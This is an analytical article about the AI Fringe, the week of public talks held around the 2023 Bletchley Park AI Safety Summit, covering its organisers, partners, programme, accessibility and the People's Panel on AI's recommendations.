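# The AI Fringe, the public events held alongside the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

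## Why the AI Fringe was set up and who organised it

The AI Fringe was a week of talks and panels on artificial intelligence (AI) that were open to the public. It ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, mostly at the British Library in London, with further events elsewhere in the United Kingdom. In British usage, a fringe is the unofficial programme that grows up around a festival or party conference. Here the official event was the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. Only the government's guests could attend the summit.

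### The Bletchley summit and its guest list

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction first published by the UK government on 25 September, sets out the summit's purpose. The government wanted to start an international conversation about the risks of "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. It was most concerned about misuse, such as an attacker using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and about losing control of advanced systems.

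The government acknowledged that AI does other kinds of harm, including misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. It argued that these were better dealt with through existing international efforts by the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process, and through the domestic work that followed its own policy paper on AI regulation. On this view, a summit on the same subjects would only duplicate that work.

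The summit was to have around 100 attendees because, according to the introduction, its objectives called for a small and focused discussion. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, gave a different reason on X, which was that the venue was small. Both reasons may be true.

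The UK government chose the summit's guests. Its final list of confirmed attendees names 120 governments and organisations, not individuals: 27 governments, seven multilateral bodies, 46 universities, research institutes and civil society organisations, and 40 others, nearly all companies. No trade union is on the list. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal engagement in early September, while Clifford and his fellow representative Jonathan Black began talks with other countries and the leading AI developers. The closest thing to a published criterion is a remark that guests would be those who "have already done thinking in this area".

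For people not invited to the summit, the government offered question-and-answer sessions on social media, a livestream of the keynote speeches and four official pre-summit events, one each with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The programme later grew to 24 events, by the government's count. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, noted in its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) that the four events also appeared to be invitation-only, and doubted whether any of this amounted to engagement.

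### The open letter

On 30 October, the day the Fringe opened, critics of the summit sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Adam Cantwell-Corn's press announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, gives the number of signatories as more than 100, but in one place this figure counts only organisations and in another it includes individual experts and campaigners.

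The signatories objected to the summit's guest list and agenda. They wrote that the government had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and had involved civil society only selectively. They also objected that it had let the summit focus on remote "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They said algorithms were already getting people fired and marking them down for loans because of their postcode, and that police forces were using discredited prediction tools. They asked to take part on equal terms, both at Bletchley and in the work that followed.

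A few of the letter's signatories were already on the government's guest list, including the AI Now Institute and Mozilla (listed as its foundation). Their inclusion weakens the charge that the summit was a "closed door event", but it is consistent with the milder complaint that involvement had been selective.

Sunak had defended the focus in a speech at the Royal Society four days earlier. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported him as saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk at present, but that the consequences would be grave enough to justify the attention. He also wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on the nature of such risks.

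The dispute was more about whether anyone was dealing properly with AI's other risks than about whether catastrophic risk is real. A narrow summit was a sensible division of labour if the domestic and international processes on the government's list were adequate. The letter's signatories plainly thought they were not. Civil society contributors to the Fringe's joint paper later agreed, calling existing UK regulation of AI insufficient and voluntary codes for companies ineffective.

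### What the Fringe was for

The Fringe responded to the same shortage of seats, but the letter did not prompt it. Connected by Data had mentioned an "AI Summit Fringe" a month before the letter, in its digest of 29 September, with "further details to follow". Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Horizon Scanner* (2023) gave the same dates a day later and pointed readers to a website. These two newsletters are the earliest known mentions, and no dated launch announcement has come to light, so the public appears to have had about a month's notice.

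The organisers set down three goals in the AI Fringe's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* (2024), the joint paper they published the following February:

- to bring companies, civil society and universities together to share their views on making AI safe and useful;
- to provide a platform for all communities, including historically underrepresented ones;
- to improve understanding of AI and its impacts so that organisations could harness its benefits.

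None of these goals commits the Fringe to changing anything at Bletchley. This matters when judging the event because the signatories of the open letter wanted a say in the summit itself, which no outside event could give them. The third goal, unlike the second, concerns organisations that want to use AI, and a firm selling AI services could have written it.

The partners did not agree about the summit either. Angie Ma is a co-founder of Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies. In Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023), she said the government was right to focus on the newest models, and justified the Fringe on the grounds that a government summit can hold only so many people. Mozilla and the Open Data Institute, also Fringe partners, signed the letter attacking that focus. The Fringe could include both views because its goals did not address which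 was right.

### Organiser, partners and money

Milltown Partners, a communications and public policy consultancy, organised the Fringe. Gina Neff, an academic who spoke on one of the panels, named the company as the organiser in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023). The company was still running events under the AI Fringe name in 2026, as its invitation to *AI Fringe x techUK* shows.

The firm's usual work is relevant to judging its role. According to its entry in a directory of lobbying firms, Best in Brussels' *Milltown Partners* (2026), it advises clients on the communications and policy problems "that define their reputations", and its Brussels office sells "policy influencing", which means reaching the right officials at the right moment. That office's clients include Mozilla and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. An attendee could fairly have asked whom the firm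 served in 2023, which can't be determined from a 2026 client list.

Milltown organised the Fringe with others. Clifford Chance wrote in September that it was organising the event with partners including Milltown, Google DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies. By the end of October Clifford Chance was calling itself a co-host. Clifford Chance and Milltown had just published a joint study, based on focus groups in three countries, of what the public expects from companies that use AI. Faculty described itself as a founding partner. Some partners ran whole days of their own. On 1 November the Institute for the Future of Work, with Warwick Business School, led a day about work, held at the Shard, a London skyscraper, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *IFOW x AI Fringe Summit* (2023).

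The Perspectives paper lists 24 partners at the end. Sorting them into categories takes some judgement (the Partnership on AI could go in either of the first two rows), but the balance between categories is clear enough.

| Type of partner | Partners | Also on the Bletchley guest list |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations (12) | Accenture, Barclays, Bureau Bureau, Clifford Chance, Faculty, Ginkgo Bioworks, Google DeepMind, Milltown Partners, Phoenix Court, Startup Coalition, techUK, Workday | Faculty, Google DeepMind, techUK |
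| Civil society (7) | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Colorintech, Institute for the Future of Work, Mozilla, Open Data Institute, Partnership on AI | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla, Partnership on AI |
| Academic and professional bodies (5) | Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, British Standards Institution (BSI), Responsible AI UK, Royal Academy of Engineering | Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Responsible AI UK |

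Half the partners came from business, and ten of the 24 had places at Bletchley as well. No trade union was a partner, so on this point the Fringe's coalition had the same gap as the government's guest list. Connected by Data is missing too, although it helped edit the paper and organised the People's Panel on AI, the group of randomly selected citizens who followed the week. (The Turing Institute's presence invites a confusion of names: its own AI UK Fringe is a separate set of events around the institute's AI UK conference.)

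It is mostly unknown who paid for the AI Fringe. Faculty (2023) called itself a "proud sponsor" of the series in an invitation to a cocktail evening on 2 November. No budget, list of sponsors or record of the amounts given has been found, and it is unclear which other partners gave money and which gave rooms or staff time.

### The case for and against a mixed coalition

Milltown and its first partners chose to include industry as well as civil society, though they could have built a counter-summit from civil society alone. In the foreword to the Perspectives paper, they called this mixture "the essential factor to the event's success". They were judging their own event, but Mercedes Bunz, an academic quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, also thought the Fringe had successfully demonstrated "AI for everyone". She pointed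 to Google DeepMind and the British Academy taking part alongside small research groups. A mixed event also lets campaigners question developers in person, and large partners bring speakers, premises and ministers that a small charity would struggle to get.

The complaint in the open letter, however, was that the companies building frontier AI already had too much influence over the debate. Google DeepMind had a place at Bletchley, and partnering with the Fringe gave it a second platform in a week meant to widen the conversation. It also hosted a party at its headquarters after a day of Fringe panels, with a speech by Donelan, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's diary of the week. Neff recorded that two nights later DeepMind's head of policy and an investor invited a small group from the summit and the Fringe to dinner. Such dinners are useful to those who attend,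 but attendance again depends on an invitation.

Some people in civil society wanted a separate event. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, Rachel Coldicutt (2023) announced the AI and Society Forum, which her organisation, Promising Trouble, produced on 31 October. It had 154 free tickets for campaigners, activists and others "who aren't supported by big institutions". Coldicutt criticised the summit, but the forum's hosts thought the Fringe was leaving people out too. The registration page for the *AI and Society Forum* reserved tickets by group so that people under-represented at "the other events around the AI Fringe and Safety Summit" could come. The forum was not a boycott, since it set aside some tickets for business and Promising Trouble contributed to the civil society chapter of the Perspectives paper.

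The mix of partners suits the Fringe's first goal, bringing the sectors together, better than its second. An organiser who wants AI developers to face questions can invite them to speak without making them partners. The Fringe made them partners, which left it less independent of them. Nobody published who paid for what, so outsiders have no good way to check what the partners got in return.

### How independent the Fringe was

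The organisers of the AI Fringe wrote in the Perspectives paper that it "was a separate event to the AI Safety Summit". AIhub, a news site about AI research, made the stronger claim in its notice *AI Fringe* (2023) that the event ran "completely independently".

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, was involved in both the official summit and the Fringe. On 12 October it held one of the four official pre-summit events with Donelan's department, a private roundtable on AI for the public good whose results were to feed into planning for the summit. On 30 October it held a free public panel on AI and work with University College London as part of the Fringe. The Academy lists both events on a single web page, where it repeats that the Fringe was separate from the summit. It was also on the Bletchley guest list.

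Among the other partners, techUK and the Turing Institute also held official pre-summit events, and BSI worked with the government on the wider programme. Individuals had links to the government too. Sana Khareghani, AI policy lead at Responsible AI UK, had earlier run its Office for Artificial Intelligence, according to King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023).

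None of this shows that the government controlled the Fringe. There is no sign that officials chose its speakers or funded it, and an academy can advise a department in private and still hold an open debate. The Fringe can fairly be called "independent" in the sense that the government did not run it. But many of its backers were already advising the government or going to Bletchley, so the word could wrongly suggest that they were outsiders.

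Ministers were comfortable with the Fringe. In her speech on its first morning, *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, Donelan thanked Milltown Partners by name and said that events like the Fringe were "absolutely crucial" to making sure that the voices of broader society were heard. That same day, the open letter's signatories complained of being shut out. The Fringe let Donelan point to a wider conversation without inviting more people to Bletchley.

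## How the programme was put together and who could take part

Donelan's speech opened five days of talks at the Knowledge Centre, the British Library's conference building on Euston Road. Each day had a theme, and AIhub published the list when the recordings came out. The subjects in the table come from the fullest record of the sessions, which Connected by Data compiled.

| Day | Theme | Main subjects |
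|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 October | Expanding the conversation: AI for everyone | AI and society, hype, privilege and inequality, responsible research |
| Tuesday 31 October | Expanding the conversation: Defining AI safety in practice | The meaning of AI safety, standards, evaluating AI, verifying content |
| Wednesday 1 November | Digging deeper: AI, biology, people, culture and climate | Creative industries, public involvement, biotechnology, climate, competition |
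| Thursday 2 November | Digging deeper: Work, safety, law and democracy | Jobs and skills, engineering, bias and law, regulators, elections, open source |
| Friday 3 November | Looking ahead: What next for AI? | Responses to the summit from politicians, officials and people who had attended |

The programme followed the summit's calendar. Sessions on the two days before the summit covered more than frontier AI, and those held during it focused on particular fields. By Friday, people who had been at Bletchley could come to the library and talk about the summit.

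Thursday's talks on work and democracy could not have affected the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main agreement, because governments published it on Wednesday. Monday's talks were probably too late as well, since officials usually settle such texts in advance.

### Before the summit

On Monday, John Thornhill of the Financial Times chaired a panel on getting past the hype about AI. Two of the three speakers came from Fringe partner companies: Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, and Shaheen Sayed, who ran Accenture's business in the UK, Ireland and Africa. The third was Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher. According to Faculty's *AI safety and future of work* (2023), Véliz predicted that consumers would demand transparency and that a company using AI in a "completely trustworthy" way would "win this race". Warner wanted progress "at the right pace", and Sayed wanted government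 and business to work together on regulation. Few people would object to these views, but Faculty chose which remarks to quote, and the discussion itself may have been sharper.

A later panel discussed how to stop AI from entrenching privilege. The speakers were Harriet Harman, a Labour MP, Adrian Joseph, a board member of the insurer Direct Line, and Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub. Bonyo brought up the people who could not get into Britain to take part. Afterwards Martha Lane Fox, an entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, hosted researchers from Responsible AI UK, who had been consulting people around the country. Drawing on those consultations, Neff, who leads Responsible AI UK's strategy group, warned that discussions of responsible AI could ignore regional economies. Lane Fox had seen this regional unevenness herself at meetings in Doncaster.

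Tuesday's theme was "safety", a term the summit used narrowly. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave a keynote on how to define it. In a recorded panel on the same question, highlighted by AIhub, speakers discussed how existing safety rules earn trust by managing a broad range of risks as well as the most extreme ones.

That afternoon Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who co-founded the Open Data Institute, appeared with Chloe Smith, a Conservative MP who had stood in for Donelan as technology secretary earlier that year. Neff recorded Shadbolt's view of frontier models: "There is nothing at home in the circuits." Shadbolt added that they would never become conscious. A system can cause harm without being conscious, so this matters less to safety than it may seem to. The speakers also described AI as a complex risk that could extend across public services,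 so Shadbolt wanted schools to teach children a new kind of "digital civics".

The audience also heard from industry. Davies (2023) noted in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was by then Meta's president of global affairs, appeared with Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times. Around the same time, Clegg said at an event in London that fears about AI resembled the old "moral panic" about video games. Hogg (2023) reported the remark in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears …* but didn't name the event, so it may have been a different one.

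### While the summit was meeting

Wednesday had the most mixed programme of the week. Anna Marie Wagner of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company and Fringe partner, gave one keynote, and Marcus Bokkerink of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave another, on consumers and competition.

In the session on public involvement, speakers including Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, discussed the case for permanent ways of consulting people about AI. Members of the People's Panel asked from the floor whether the discussion should start from what is good for society and only then turn to technology (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*). It was a fair question for the Fringe as a whole, since many of its sessions were about how AI would affect a particular field. Panel members also found the day's examples of AI for climate action very limited.

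Thursday's sessions ran from 08:30 to 16:30, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023). The day began with the topic of work, and Neff spoke on a panel about how AI would change the skills people need. Another speaker, Wilson Wong of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, said workers and companies were asking themselves, "Is all of this up to me?" Neff took this as an argument for regulation, because without it the risks of frontier models fall on the people who use them.

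Paul Dongha, who was in charge of AI ethics at Lloyds Banking Group, was more optimistic at a panel on skills, where he called AI a "co-pilot" that would make people more productive and more satisfied in their jobs. Faculty reported that he was spending much of his time reassuring Lloyds staff who worked with data that they were not about to lose their jobs. One employer's assurance to its own staff is weak evidence about employment in general, and his having to keep repeating it suggests that the staff were worried.

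Four UK regulators that coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) also had a panel, introduced by the DRCF's chief executive, Kate Jones. The speakers whom the DRCF (2023) announced came from the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. The DRCF reported the next day that they had discussed their joint work on AI and a planned "AI and Digital Hub", which would advise businesses whose products fall under several regulators. The session was directly relevant to the dispute over the summit's agenda, because the government was relying partly on domestic regulation to deal with the harms that the summit left out.

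Marietje Schaake of Stanford University spoke in the session on democracy the day after she attended the Bletchley summit, where she had drawn attention to calls for randomly selected citizens to sit on AI advisory bodies. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) lists her fellow speakers as Ed Vaizey of the House of Lords, Andy Parsons of Adobe, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, and Seyi Akiwowo of Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse.

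The talk on open-source AI, "Striking the balance", was less balanced than its title suggested, because neither speaker was an obvious sceptic. Peter Cihon of GitHub, which hosts software code, and Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, had half an hour to discuss the benefits and risks of generative models that developers publish for others to use and modify. OpenUK said the talk would include some discussion of liability and safety.

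### After the summit

Friday's speakers included people who could report on Bletchley first-hand. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's representatives for the summit, took part in the closing panels, as did Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman. Bonyo returned for a panel with British and American officials.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review then interviewed two people who had attended the summit, Bennett and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind. Ibrahim was pleased that the week had brought so many voices into the conversation and wanted to build on it. Bennett agreed. She said there had been plenty of "good general conversations and declarations", and the task was to turn them into "hard legislation and laws" and make sure someone had the capacity to carry them out.

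### Sessions that partners put together

Milltown Partners left some of the programme to other organisations, which chose a subject and found the speakers. The clearest example is Tuesday's hour-long panel on standards, the agreed technical rules that companies can follow to show that a product is safe or well made. The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory, curated the panel. The Hub's *Standards for responsible AI (AI Fringe)* (2023) gives the purpose as discussing what standards can do for responsible AI, including the safety of frontier models, and why writing them takes international cooperation and a wide range of participants.

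Its five speakers fitted that purpose fairly well. They came from the University of Cambridge, BSI, the technology company Dragonfly, Digital Catapult, which helps businesses adopt new technology, and Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. But BSI publishes standards and helps run the Hub. An organisation that curates a session on its own work has expertise and contacts that a communications firm would lack, though it is unlikely to invite people who doubt that the work is worthwhile.

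Other partners were similarly prominent. A Faculty director hosted the skills panel. The Open Data Institute's head of policy, Resham Kotecha, moderated the session with Shadbolt, the institute's co-founder. No account has been found of how Milltown divided time among partners or whether it rejected any proposals.

Organisations outside the 24 partners could also run sessions. On Friday the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties for artists, organised a discussion at the library about protecting creators, according to Creative UK's *Takeaways from the AI & Creativity*. Bergson's *Event Report* describes a disagreement there. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lawyer at Brunel University, thought that artists would still need licensing however inventive their business models became. In a second conversation, the filmmaker Justin Hackney said that AI could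 make people "more human again" by freeing them from the keyboard.

Several speakers appeared more than once. Bennett, Bonyo, Parsons and Smith each spoke at the library on two days. Anna Thomas, the director of the Institute for the Future of Work, spoke at the British Academy on Monday and at the library on Thursday, and her institute ran its own day of events in between. Some repetition is normal when organisers have to fill five days quickly, but a count of speaking slots would overstate how many people spoke at the Fringe.

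### Events at other venues

The Fringe also listed events that other organisations hosted elsewhere. Queen Mary University of London led one of these, a one-day meeting in its Octagon hall on fairer global governance of AI, with the Turing Institute, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI and the think tank Big Innovation Centre. Big Innovation Centre's *AI at a Turning Point* lists panels on children's rights, on global data justice and on international governance and model evaluation. The announced speakers included people from UNICEF, Strathmore University in Kenya and CIPESA, which works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa. The day was to end with the launch of eight workbooks updating the official guidance on AI ethics and safety for British public bodies.

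King's College London had two events at Science Gallery London, its public gallery near London Bridge. In one, Gabrielle Samuel of King's questioned common assumptions about AI's promise to solve problems such as climate change. The other, "Ethics in the Machine", took place on 1 November. It was part of a season that the gallery had developed with the arts organisation FutureEverything, so the Fringe was including an existing event. *Science Gallery London announces autumn programme*, published by King's, listed Urvashi Aneja, who studies technology in the global south, and Sasha Brown of Google DeepMind as speakers. According to the gallery's *Watch again*, the final panel instead had Rachel Adams of the think tank Research ICT Africa and a different DeepMind employee, alongside Sanjay Modgil of King's and Rachel Coldicutt. Caitlin Bentley, another King's academic, chaired a Fringe panel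 on gender disparities in AI.

Two other events were less formal than a panel. At the Hopes and Fears Lab, also on 1 November, visitors talked with scientists in a cardboard "lab" about AI in health, work or creative life, with a 15-minute timer. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public (KCESP) ran it with other Cambridge groups, and reported that some people turned the timer over to keep talking. At FuturePub, an evening at a ping-pong club in Farringdon, each speaker had five minutes to talk and five for questions, and anyone who overran lost question time.

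All of these events were in London. Donelan had spoken of events in Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol, Edinburgh "and beyond", but she named none of them, and no event in those cities has been found that was clearly part of the Fringe. The closest is an earlier stop by the Hopes and Fears Lab at Parker's Piece, a park in Cambridge. KCESP describes the lab as going there first "and then on to central London as part of" the Fringe, which suggests that only the London visit counted. Other events may well have taken place, but describing the Fringe as a nationwide programme would require a list of them.

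### Tickets, recordings and attendance

Every event with a known admission price was free. OpenUK listed its talk at the library as free with registration, and the British Academy's panel on work was also free. The People's Panel's presentation on Friday, at Friends House across the road from the library, also required registration, which closed at noon on Wednesday. ai@cam's *The Hopes and Fears Lab* (2023) advertised free entry to the lab from 10:00 to 16:00 with no booking. Local residents with no interest in AI policy were much more likely to drop in there than to register for a panel on standards, and KCESP reported that people came in from St Pancras and Somers Town, the neighbourhoods around the library.

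The library sessions took place on weekdays, and Thursday's ran for roughly office hours. People whose employers would not count a conference as work had to take leave or watch online. The DRCF said in advance that the organisers would livestream every session and put it on the Fringe's YouTube channel. Queen Mary planned to stream its event as part of the Fringe. By the Monday after the Fringe closed, AIhub was directing readers to recordings from all five days.

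The Perspectives paper gives no attendance figure for the British Library or viewing figure for the livestream, and neither has been found elsewhere.

The only turnout figure available is for FuturePub, which the research technology company Digital Science ran. The company's *FuturePub London* reports that all 250 initial tickets were taken well before the evening and that about 180 people came, a record for the series. If everyone who came had a ticket, more than a quarter of ticket-holders stayed away. That is a useful warning for anyone planning a similar event, but FuturePub was held in a ping-pong club with pizza, so it is a poor guide to turnout at the library. Digital Science also credited the Fringe with bringing in new people.

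### Visas

According to Neff, Bonyo described on Monday her own journey to get into the UK to speak about these issues, and then asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. The number was probably a figure of speech. Free tickets were little help to people who could not enter the country. The same problem affects any public event on a global subject held in a country with strict border controls, because the organisers do not control who is allowed in.

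Those lawyers could watch the stream, but no account mentions a way for online viewers to ask the speakers questions, as the People's Panel did from the floor. Online viewers also missed the conversations between sessions, which Neff thought were among the best things about the Fringe. On Tuesday alone she talked at the library with a master's student, a specialist in standards and a professor of safety-critical systems.

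The organisers could not issue visas, but they could have given people more than a month's notice in which to apply for them.

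## How the discussions were turned into recommendations

The week led to two sets of written advice. The 11 members of the People's Panel on AI followed the talks for four days and presented seven recommendations on the Friday afternoon. The Perspectives paper has one chapter each for academia, civil society, industry and the panel.

### Recruiting the People's Panel

Tim Davies, research and practice director at Connected by Data, got the idea for the panel from a podcast episode on citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review. In the Oregon review, a small group of randomly chosen voters studies a ballot measure and writes a statement about it for the rest of the electorate. According to Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes*, Davies then sent round a "rough concept note" proposing that citizens review the Bletchley summit and the Fringe. In this kind of exercise, usually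 called a deliberative review, participants learn about an event, discuss it with help from facilitators and report their conclusions. The team had six weeks to design and run the panel.

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for such panels by lottery, sent details to an opt-in list, and more than 490 people expressed an interest. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that it drew a stratified random sample of 12 from this group, meaning that the lottery was constrained so that the sample matched the population on chosen characteristics. According to Tennison and Davies in *Let's give people power over AI*, these were age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, deprivation, and whether people lived in urban or rural areas. Members were aged between 22 and 70. Some felt confident explaining how AI works, and others were completely new to the subject.

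The short notice affected who could come. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), an account of a talk by Davies, mentions a higher target for retirees because they were the people free to attend in person. All 12 members joined an introductory Zoom call on 25 October, but only 11 took part in London, and the organisers' bulletins do not explain why. KCESP described the members as coming from across the UK, but the bulletins consistently say England.

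### Four days in London

Hopkins Van Mil, a public dialogue firm, led the discussions. On Tuesday its facilitators started with AI that members already knew, such as smart speakers, social media and food delivery. People who have never heard of a frontier model can still say who should control the recordings from a smart speaker, and Davies argued that their answers could guide the regulation of newer systems too. After their first sessions at the British Library, members reflected on the day for an hour with Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation.

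On Wednesday the members tried generative AI tools. When someone asked ChatGPT who the prime minister was, it named Boris Johnson, as of its last update in January 2022. Many members had not realised that such a model learns from data collected up to a certain date. They then questioned scientists at a private session of the Hopes and Fears Lab. One member concluded that medical AI could not do better than existing doctors where data was missing. A facilitator told Davies that understanding AI's limits seemed to make people more hopeful. Tennison and Davies later suggested that this was because AI had become "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield". One member, though, was "still on the fence", with different hopes and concerns from before.

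Thursday brought the panel as close to Bletchley as it would get. At the offices of Digital Catapult, members watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary, where working groups had reported their conclusions. Back at the library they had a discussion of their own with four experts on who should do what in governing AI. Connected by Data listed them as Katie Arthur from the technology department, Martin Tisné of the philanthropic group Luminate, Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. None of the four worked for an AI company, although industry's role was part of the subject. (Members had heard Meta's Nick Clegg on Tuesday, but from the audience.)

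The day ended with a "postcard from the future" that described 2028 if AI was going well. Members imagined progress in cancer research, higher crop yields, automated cars and less time spent on screens. They spent Friday morning drafting their recommendations and presented them at 13:30.

The OECD's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* recommends that participants question experts and advocates, including some they have chosen themselves. The panel had plenty of chances to ask questions, but the organisers had invited experts to volunteer as witnesses, and the bulletins do not mention members choosing any. Henrietta Hopkins of Hopkins Van Mil had worried that six weeks was not enough time to do deliberation well. She told Connected by Data (2024) afterwards that the team had kept to its principles, and that she was trying to use "lightning deliberation"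 in other work.

### The seven recommendations

Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the list on the day of the presentation. In slightly shortened form, the panel recommended:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global south.
2. A system of governance for AI in the UK with citizens at the heart of decisions. Roundtables of scientists, ethicists, civil society, industry and others would supply evidence, and government and citizens would work with them on decisions.
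3. Awareness raising about AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition, with training, into a world of work alongside AI, so that nobody is left behind. Employers could pay into a tax fund for retraining.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, which would include keeping the People's Panel going.
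6. Inclusive collaboration to set out a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency from stakeholders at all times. One example is a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect intellectual property but allow sharing when things go wrong.

The Perspectives paper prints the same list, though its commentary once refers to awareness raising as number 4.

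Some of the recommendations would help an official much more than others. The fourth names a possible source of money, and the seventh offers a mechanism that an engineer could start to design, though it doesn't settle who could see the recording. In the panel's list, the developer could share it "openly", whereas the commentary describes a tamper-proof record for investigators and inquiries, a much narrower group. The sixth is too general for anyone to tell whether a government had followed it.

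Recommendations 2 and 5 call for more public involvement, which Connected by Data campaigns for. Tennison and Davies write that they asked the panel to envision how people might be involved in decisions about AI. A group that has just spent four days being listened to will probably answer that people should be involved more. The answer may still be right, and members argued for it on their own terms, pointing out that the state already trusts citizens to decide cases on juries. But it is weaker evidence of public demand than if members had raised the subject unprompted.

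The facilitators later used flip charts and transcripts to write up the discussions behind the list. Their report, which Davies summarised in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, includes the panel's "red lines". Members did not want AI to increase inequality, abuse personal data, or replace human contact where such contact is best for society, and they wanted to keep it out of critical roles such as judge and juror. These limits are easier to apply than some of the recommendations, because someone can check a particular product against them.

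### The response and the follow-up

People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google were among those who responded at the presentation. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, said some of the points were already part of the debate but that "we haven't heard enough from the people". Another attendee found it humbling to realise "how in the weeds we get". A third liked the recommendation on work because it was specific, mentioning training and taxes. Davies asked everyone present whether they would commit to championing any of the recommendations. The responses Connected by Data quoted were warm, but none included such a commitment.

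The panel continued for a while after the week ended, in line with recommendation 5, although the organisers had not planned for this. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* reports monthly Zoom meetings, with staff support until the end of March 2024. Two members, Janet Wiegold and Sharif Hassan, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December, and Wiegold spoke at a school conference in Truro in January. The panel relied on a campaign group's staff time, and a permanent body would need a sponsor with more money. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a later report that recommended the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI.

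Connected by Data also wrote a policy brief, *Involving the public in AI policymaking*, asking the organisers of future summits and conferences to run a deliberative review alongside them. It asked sponsors to set money aside for these reviews and decision-makers to use the results. It said a review would cost a small share of an event's total budget, but outsiders cannot check this for the Fringe because its budget is unpublished.

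### What 11 people can represent

Under the OECD's standard, participants should be "a microcosm of the general public", chosen by random sampling. A group of 11 is too small to be much of a microcosm. If one adult in ten holds a certain view about AI, a random group of 11 has a 31% chance (0.9 to the power of 11) of including nobody who holds it. *Quality standards for citizens' assemblies*, from the German site Bürgerrat, gives 35 to 200 members as enough to reflect a society's diversity. With 35 people, the chance of missing that view falls below 3%. Stratifying the sample by age or region helps only if opinions vary with those traits.

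The members had also selected themselves before the lottery, by joining the list and then expressing an interest in this panel. People who dislike such exercises, or could not take four weekdays off, were unlikely to be on it. No member came from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, although recommendation 2 concerns the governance of the whole UK.

A panel of this size is more useful for finding out what people ask and how they reason once they have had time to learn. Davies gave this reason in *People's Panel on AI* for choosing deliberation over a poll. By Friday the members were no longer typical of the public, and weren't meant to be. Margaret Colling, a member, said in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* that they had become "powerful representatives of our various communities". They could speak from experience of those communities, although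 the communities had not chosen them to do so.

The Perspectives paper acknowledges in its chapter on the panel that no one group can speak for the entire public and that members did not agree on every point. It loosely describes them as people who had little knowledge of AI on Monday and could add to the debate by Friday. The panel's first day in London was Tuesday, and the organisers had deliberately included some people who already felt confident explaining AI.

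The 11 panel members wanted regulation with real penalties. Later polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by TechRound, found that 89% of a nationally representative sample supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, so the panel's view on this was evidently not unusual. A poll of this kind would be a poor test of the roundtables in recommendation 2, because most respondents would be hearing of them for the first time.

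### How the Perspectives paper was written

Unlike the panel, which had to agree on a single list, contributors to the Perspectives paper did not have to agree with anyone outside their own sector. In the foreword, the AI Fringe organisers explained that each chapter summarises the consensus within one group, "rather than across groups", and that opinions varied even within groups. They had not expected the four perspectives to align, and wanted to show policymakers where there was broad agreement and where the remaining differences would require a choice. The three sector chapters were all to cover regulation, skills and the adoption of AI.

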